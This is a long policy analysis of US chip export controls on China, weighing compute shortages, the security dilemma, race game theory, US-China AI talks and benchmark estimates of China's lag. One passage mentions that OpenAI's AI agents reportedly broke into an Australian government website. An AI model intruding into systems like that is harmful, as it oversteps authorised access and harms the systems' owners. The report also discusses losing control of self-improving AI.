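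The most detailed account comes from minutes of a May 2026 meeting between Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and investors. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang put his company 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and blamed computing power for every difference in talent, models and applications. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang estimated that it would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950, to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026).

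Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg, whose report Fortune (2026) carried, had not verified them. If they are genuine, Liang was asking for money at the time, and a lack of chips is a flattering explanation for being behind because it implies that more investment will fix the problem.

According to the minutes, Liang also blamed factors other than export controls. He said that China invests less capital in AI, and that DeepSeek could not afford a model of the largest size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. Controls may raise the price of chips, but they do not explain why American companies have so much more to spend. In the translated extracts published by The Low Down (2026), he said that DeepSeek's main gap after initial training was in carefully labelled data. American laboratories had started on this earlier, and neither money nor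 chips would help DeepSeek catch up faster.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, took a similar view at the Beijing conference. He named chipmaking machines as a bottleneck, but he thought it mattered more that few Chinese researchers were willing to take big risks on unproven ideas.

These statements are good evidence that a chip shortage held back Chinese companies' research and services, but weaker evidence for McGuire's claim that the shortage will get worse. In May, two months after Lau's remarks, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that he expected the shortage to ease as Chinese chipmakers increased production, according to Business Day's *Tencent’s 9% growth misses forecast as it ramps up AI investment* (2026).

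### The lead that Anthropic thinks is possible

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It wrote that the United States might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted quickly against distillation of American models and against Chinese developers' access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

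Anthropic described two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects AI to transform economies and the balance of power. In the version it prefers, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models do not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology. In the other, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic also sees a longer delay as a way to make the race less dangerous, because it fears that companies in such a close contest would skip safety measures and that governments would be reluctant to require them.

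Rhodium Group's estimates allow a rough check of Anthropic's range. The firm calculates that the United States would have twelve times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times, if it strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200 sales. If American training runs quadruple in size every year, as in the table, doubling the US advantage in computing power adds six months to China's lag. Adding that to the eight-month lag Mallaby estimated in June gives 14 months, near the lower end of the range.

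By the same formula, a six-to-one gap in chips should already mean a lag of more than 15 months, almost twice Mallaby's figure, so Chinese developers seem to do better than their share of chips would predict. They may be concentrating their chips on a few large projects, as Harithas suggests, or learning from American models through distillation. If distillation explains much of the difference, Anthropic is right that chip controls alone will not produce a two-year lead.

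Anthropic would profit from such a lead. It sells access to its models, while Chinese laboratories offer cheaper ones and give many away. In the scenario it prefers, Chinese companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Some of the distillation it wants Congress to outlaw is copying from its own products. McGuire and Heim, who do not sell AI models, also think the American advantage in chips is worth protecting, so that part of the case does not depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's claim that a lead of up to two years is within reach deserves more suspicion.

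### What would count against the argument

McGuire's argument implies that the lag will widen. If the gap in computing power grew over several generations of models but the lag on the same tests did not, either chips would matter less than he thinks or something else would be making up for the shortage. His forecast for 2027 and 2028 is more specific, and would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, a Chinese laboratory had used chips inside China to train a model as good as the best American ones, in a few months and without large new American chip sales.

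Disagreement about the length of the lag makes the first test harder. DeepSeek's researchers estimated it at three to six months in April 2026. A month later, according to the minutes, their founder put it at 12 to 18 months. Someone who wanted to show that the lag had widened could compare these two estimates, although nothing had changed in between.

Defenders of the policy can also explain away almost any result. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that Chinese complaints, shortages and smuggling are all "signs of a policy that is biting". These do show that Chinese companies want American chips and cannot get enough of them lawfully. But if defenders treat shortages as evidence that the controls work, and plentiful smuggled chips only as a reason for Washington to enforce them better, then no number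 of chips reaching China would count as failure. Anthropic reasons similarly when it calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's good models to talent, loopholes and distillation.

The claim that the controls work but were badly enforced can be tested if it is split into two parts, either of which could be wrong while the other is right. The first is that stricter enforcement reduces the computing power Chinese developers can use. The second is that having less computing power makes their models fall further behind.

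Feith's best example for the first part is the Netherlands, which has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. Leakier controls on finished chips have had less effect. The comparison supports the case for enforcement, although EUV machines are also far harder to copy or smuggle than chips.

The November rule on remote access could test both parts of this argument. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies got about two-fifths of their AI computing power by renting it abroad. If the rule removes most of that and Chinese models released from late 2027 onwards are no further behind, the argument for gaining time will be much weaker. But in the same interview McGuire pointed out that the rule does not apply inside the United States, and he expected Chinese companies to move their rented computing from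 Malaysia to Northern Virginia. If they do, their supply will hardly fall, and the rule will not test whether having less computing power slows them down. Analysts therefore need to track how much computing power Chinese companies actually have, rather than how strict the rules look.

Even a successful test would not excuse years of weak enforcement. The failures Heim lists include the 2022 rules, which let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips that DeepSeek later used, and a leak about coming restrictions, after which Chinese companies stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for several years. Some failures like these are likely under any policy that relies on a few officials to police a profitable trade. The fair comparison is between no controls and controls enforced as well as Washington can manage over many years.

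Nobody yet knows how many chips leaked to China. Feith cites estimates of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents smuggled in through 2025. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) wrote on 5 December that the most important purpose of that week's hearings in Congress had been to find out how many Nvidia chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies, and that Huang had not provided the number. If the true number is near the top of the range Feith cites, Chinese developers had far more chips than the rules allowed, and their good models are weaker evidence of what they could do without those chips.

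## The case that restriction feeds the race

Sceptics and defenders of the controls disagree about how much computing power the policy denies China. Other critics think the policy would fail to prevent a race even if it denied China nearly all computing power. They argue that a country has more reason to race once its main rival has cut it off from an important technology, because it has to wonder what the rival plans to do with the advantage.

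### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. One state builds missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure they are only for protection, so it builds some too. The first state sees this and decides it was right to be afraid. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted an arms race.

The same thing can happen with chips. Washington restricted them because it feared what China could do with advanced AI. To Beijing, a rival that wants the largest possible lead looks like one that might use that lead against China. Beijing therefore has reason to spend more on its own chips and models, and Washington can cite that spending as proof of a race and tighten the controls again.

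Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI could make the dilemma especially severe. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles but can measure its AI ability only with imprecise tests, so the two sides may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the balance of power could also shift before the slower side can respond, which gives that side a reason to act early.

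Unlike a missile, which makes its owner stronger, a chip control works by making the other side weaker. This makes the control look more hostile, but it also leaves the other side with fewer chips to race with. The critics are right only if the added motive to race outweighs the loss of chips. It might, because a laboratory that is short of chips can still hurry by skipping safety tests, which also frees the chips those tests would have used.

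Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, fears that the dilemma could end in war. He argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Beijing might decide to move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to reaching AGI with Taiwanese chips. Either government might also attack the other's data centres. A false belief would be enough, and Triolo thinks one is more likely when laboratories work in secret and governments do not talk.

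Rendall and his co-authors take the danger of preventive war seriously but give reasons to doubt it would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. Much of Triolo's scenario could also happen without export controls, since American companies might still approach AGI first using Taiwanese chips. The controls make the danger somewhat worse, because a China that cannot buy those chips has less to lose if a war destroys the factories that make them.

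### How the idea of a race reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

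In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for more spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, Biden officials became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and the belief spread in policy circles that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. McGuire remembers it differently. He says the officials who wrote the rules were not counting on AGI. Under Trump, beating China became an argument for deregulation and for selling American technology as widely as possible.

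Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks it says shaped Biden's policy. This connection gives little reason to distrust the article, because the article criticizes a policy that its funder helped bring about.

Talk of a race can weaken safety rules in both countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters said America would otherwise lose to China. That summer, the Trump administration opened its AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

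The Shanghai complaint is only one anecdote, but it shows how a race could spread. However, it was about Washington's rhetoric rather than its chip sales, and the two do not always match. Five months after publishing that plan, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Conversely, a government could keep the chip controls but stop talking about winning.

### Whether the first to AGI wins for good

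Much of the fear on both sides rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If AGI gives the first country that kind of power, coming second is a disaster and almost any risk seems worth taking. Otherwise, both countries can be more careful.

Alvin Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, thinks the advantage of leading in AI may be illusory. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy each advance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and software is harder to guard than fissile material. Armies are also slow to adopt new models. The Pentagon can take more than a year to certify one for sensitive work, and it reportedly planned its recent operations in Iran with a model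 that was 20 months old. Graylin argues that the United States could exploit a brief lead in superintelligence only by using the untested technology in an all-out attack, and that China would retaliate.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl also rejects the idea that the race has one finish line and one winner, and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. He thinks the United States has a large advantage in computing power, so his argument does not depend on China catching up soon.

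The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country would probably need a large lead in AI to dominate another. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. A big enough gap is hard to open, because a follower can steal the leader's model, learn from its outputs or sabotage its data centres. Self-improving AI might open the gap quickly, but the faster AI improves, the greater the risk that people lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage.

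These arguments make it doubtful that a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance. They apply less to a lead of several years, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the likelihood of a large lead an open question. A supporter of the controls could accept their reasoning and conclude that the United States needs a longer lead, but that would make the security dilemma worse. Beijing has little to fear from a rival three months ahead and much more to fear from one two years ahead, so more effective controls are also more threatening.

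### When holding back pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. By their definition, a country races if its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a country has reason to avoid anything that slows its own laboratories and to slow its rivals, as chip controls do. The controls are part of a race if Washington uses them mainly to reach AGI first, but not if it uses the time they gain to slow its own laboratories too.

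Supporters of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because it may not bring lasting dominance. In the revised table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one:

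| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. But if China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse in this table and is sometimes better, so a government that took its rival's choice as fixed would still have reason to race.

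The argument against racing therefore depends on one country's choice affecting the other's. Suppose China would race with probability *p* if the United States raced, and with probability *q* if it held back. The average payoff to the United States is 3 − 2*p* from racing and 3 − 3*q* from holding back, so holding back is better if *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If China were 90 percent likely to race when the United States raced, American restraint would have to reduce that likelihood to below 60 percent. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. In that case, holding back could be better even against a country that races.

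Graylin prefers to compare the rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China catches hares by putting AI to practical use. The comparison fits superintelligence poorly, because an American company might well build it without China's help. It fits safety agreements better, since a limit on dangerous AI works only if both countries keep to it.

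Graylin, Triolo and the philosophers all doubt that China is racing to AGI now. This weakens the claim that restriction feeds the race, because the controls have been in place for four years. China has worked harder on its own chips, but it was already pursuing chip independence before 2022, and a country can want its own chips without rushing to AGI. The critics can answer that the danger will come when AGI looks close and Beijing realizes what it stands to lose. That may be right, but it is a forecast of what the controls will do.

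### Retaliation with rare earths

China has also retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Triolo reports that by May 2025 it had imposed bans on rare earths and other critical minerals. Rare earths are metals used in electric motor magnets and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. At the end of September, Washington extended its export blacklist to companies owned by Chinese firms already on it. On 9 October, China announced much broader controls on rare earths.

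Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea a few weeks later. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, China agreed to suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States cut some tariffs and delayed the new blacklist rule for a year. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

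The episode shows that China can retaliate strongly enough to make Washington postpone new restrictions. It is weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because tariffs were part of the same dispute, withholding metals does not speed up Chinese AI or make a laboratory skip its tests, and both governments managed to de-escalate. But Triolo expects Western countries to respond by building their own supply chains for these minerals, just as the critics say China does for chips when it loses access to them.

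### A bargain like the treaty of 1968

The agreement Mallaby favours, to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, these members could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate about disarmament. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, both supported the treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

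The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but such a treaty might do little to slow a race. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI treaty could likewise keep the strongest models from terrorists while the United States and China kept racing. It would also be harder to enforce than a nuclear treaty, because anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. China would have to stop its laboratories from publishing their most dangerous models, even though open models are one of the main ways those laboratories win users abroad.

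Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want a more ambitious agreement on what safe development requires, with ways to check that each side complies. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcement. A country could end these sanctions by complying, as with classic sanctions but unlike the present chip controls.

### What the talks of 2026 achieved

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in May 2024, and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that AI belonged on the agenda because Chinese models would soon match the best American ones at finding security flaws. It accepted that there were good reasons to be sceptical about official talks, as some former US officials were.

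In Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for an AI protocol. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the protocol was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is close to what Mallaby wants. In September the presidents met in Washington, where they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

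Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told CNBC that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

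The incident channel could ease the security dilemma. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* notes that OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into an Australian government website. If one of them broke into a Chinese government system, Beijing might take the breach for an American attack unless someone warned it quickly. But just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

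After three presidential meetings, the talks have done something to address misunderstandings, but none of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's laboratories. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja.

The Shenzhen talks also count against part of Triolo's argument. He wrote in 2025 that American policy would go on preventing progress towards an international system for AI safety. Washington issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the talks still went ahead. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Restrictions do not rule out talks, though Beijing might have offered more without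 the restrictions.

### Whether the controls are leverage

Some supporters think the controls get China to negotiate. Bessent said in May that the two countries could talk about AI because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, Asia Times (2026) reported. Each side had an interest in claiming the stronger position, so neither explanation is good evidence of why the talks took place.

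Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more ambitious version in 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and to offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. In his view, even the most isolated adversaries would eventually do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not go to war before the United States got that far, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose.

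A restriction is also useful in a negotiation only if the country that imposed it is willing to lift it. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the administration will temporarily be unable to offer Blackwell chips, whatever China promises in return. Graylin warns that the leverage will shrink in any case as China learns to do without American technology.

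## How far Chinese AI lags behind American AI

McGuire expects China to fall further behind, while Mallaby thinks it is already too close for the difference to matter much. Researchers measure the lag by giving American and Chinese models the same tests and comparing when each country's models reached the same score. If the best Chinese model in December scores as well as the best American model did in May, the lag is seven months.

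The broadest measure is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many tests into one score, so it can compare models that were not all given the same tests. American models have held the top score since 2023.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comes close to comparing the two countries, but it leaves out China's closed models.

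Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, also compared open and closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models complete with a 50% success rate. A short lag helps Mozilla's campaign for open models, while a long one equally helps the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argue for tighter chip controls. The latest comparison is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which cites Epoch's work on two models from the autumn of 2026.

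| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 10 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
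| August 2026 | IFP | Chinese and open-weight models against the leaders, past trend | about 8 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch | China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

Most of these figures lie between four and eight months, but each depends heavily on when the lag was measured. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that scored 145 on Epoch's index, one point more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored four months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored almost the same as Alibaba's model, but by then Google had reached 154. The lag had doubled to about eight months in less than half a year, and one strong Chinese release could have shortened it again.

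The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 145, with a plausible range of 141 to 147. It also estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers about five months of progress.

The size of the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward lag is the age of the American model that China has just matched, and the forward lag is the time China will need to match today's best American model. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points behind on Epoch's index, which is seven months of progress at the usual rate, but the measured lag was only four months. American models had probably just improved unusually quickly, so Chinese developers had matched a recent model but were still far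 behind the best one. IFP forecasts the forward lag, and expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos widely by the end of 2026, about eight months after Mythos first appeared.

AISI found that two Chinese models were further behind on longer tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

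If AGI needs models that can work alone for days, the longer lag is more relevant. But AISI considers its attack results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns against applying its findings to other abilities.

### Votes, percentages and unreleased models

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

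Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The top models have ratings of around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters should prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would be the same, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent.

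Votes also measure different things from tests. Many people ask questions that both models answer well, and few voters can tell which of two long proofs is correct, so style and tone decide many of the votes. A model that is seven months behind on the hardest problems can still win almost half the votes, or even come first. According to NDTV, Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, topped Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026. That same month, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months for other Chinese models.

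Test scores have a similar weakness. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. When two models both answer over 90 percent of the questions correctly, their scores are less than 10 points apart, however much the models differ on harder problems. The gap widens again when testers switch to harder questions.

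Mozilla's September report put the best open model three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, which is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In between, American companies released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis also changed its tests, and Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones, so the lag did not grow sixfold in two months. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing how quickly the leading models gain points on the new version of the index.

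Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that many people in Washington still believe China is catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Misleading percentages may be one reason for this belief.

All these comparisons use released models, but a laboratory has a model before the public does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, adds about two months to the measured lag because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. For example, if American companies hold a finished model for three months and Chinese companies hold one for a month, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. The two-month figure is a guess, because outsiders do not know how long laboratories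 hold their models. This extra lag matters for a race to AGI because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

### Why the lag is shorter than the gap in chips suggests

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that China would be about 13 months behind the United States if the lag depended only on computing power. The institute calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It converts that difference into months based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past. The institute thinks distillation closes about 6.5 months of the gap, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures.

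The arithmetic is simple if the lag again grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power / Chinese computing power)

A fourfold advantage is then worth 6.5 months, which is why 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, can compare distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

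The formula assumes steady growth, as does the simple model in which training runs quadruple in size each year. In that model, a 16-fold gap would mean a lag of two years. A lag of 13 months for the same gap implies that the effective computing power behind the best models grows about 13-fold a year. That would happen if, for example, each year training runs quadrupled in size and better methods made each chip about three times as useful.

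The result also depends on which computing power one counts:

| American advantage | What the ratio compares | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | all high-end AI computing power in each country | about 8 months |
| 16 to 1 | the leading laboratories | 13 months |
| 50 to 1 | the AI computing power that each country's industry produces | about 18 months |

A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gives the lowest ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 percent and the Chinese share at 14 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a similar share, about an eighth. The highest ratio, from 80,000 Hours, would apply only if Chinese developers had to rely on chips made in China.

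With the national ratio, the formula predicts a lag of about eight months, which is roughly what Epoch and IFP observe, so distillation would account for almost none of the lag. The institute has a good reason to compare laboratories instead, since laboratories build the models and a country's chips are spread among many owners. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. But if Beijing gathered the country's chips in one laboratory, as Harithas thinks it could, the national ratio would become more relevant.

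How fast methods improve is also uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls. One method gives a 16-fold fall per year and another gives a 60-fold fall. If the computing power used for training runs also quadruples each year, even the slower rate cuts the expected lag for a 16-fold gap from 13 months to 8. However, MIRI measures how little computing power developers need to repeat what someone else has already done, and some of them probably do it by distillation. Its rate may therefore already include part of the effect the institute is trying to isolate.

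The evidence for the distillation figure is thin. ChinaTalk says the institute calibrated the figure on results like those of DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The gain was large, but the small model was learning from a far better one whose reasoning DeepSeek could see in full. A large Chinese model may gain much less from a slightly better American one whose reasoning is hidden.

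Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, is quoted in Hindustan Times as estimating that the gap could almost double without it. That is the same proportion as in the institute's estimate, but the article puts the current gap at only three to six months. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the outputs of American models give a Chinese model's reasoning a very good start but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's account of what three Chinese companies had used Claude for and judged the actual impact "very mixed".

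ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months by following American ones, because distillation is only one of the benefits. They can also wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data for much less than the first American buyer paid. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding, where it also thinks Chinese companies have copied most. This is consistent with copying having narrowed the gap, but Chinese companies may simply have worked hardest on coding.

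The past relationship between computing power and ability may not hold either. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that in early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5 percent of their computing power for post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. SemiAnalysis projected that the share would be 55 percent in late 2026. A rule based on initial training could overestimate or underestimate how much ability computing power adds in post-training.

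The same formula gives another rough check of Anthropic's claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. If Chinese developers could no longer copy American models, the present 16-fold advantage would be enough for a 12-month lead. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold, more than three times what it would be if China had only its own chips.

### What the lag would have been without the controls

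So far the lag has not grown in the way McGuire predicted. AISI's cyber tests put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that open models had narrowed the gap to between four and eight months over the previous two years. On Epoch's broader index, the lag in late 2026 was close to its average since 2023. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

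Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the lag could now reach nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. The tests have yet to confirm this forecast. McGuire's own forecast was mainly about 2027 and 2028, so he may still be right.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch's 14 points a year is the rate of improvement since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag amounts to a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. McGuire could fairly cite this, although he also predicted a longer lag.

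These figures don't measure how much of the lag the controls caused. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it doesn't cover the lag before them. RAND says the controls have "substantially slowed China's progress". That may be true, but nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have had without the controls.

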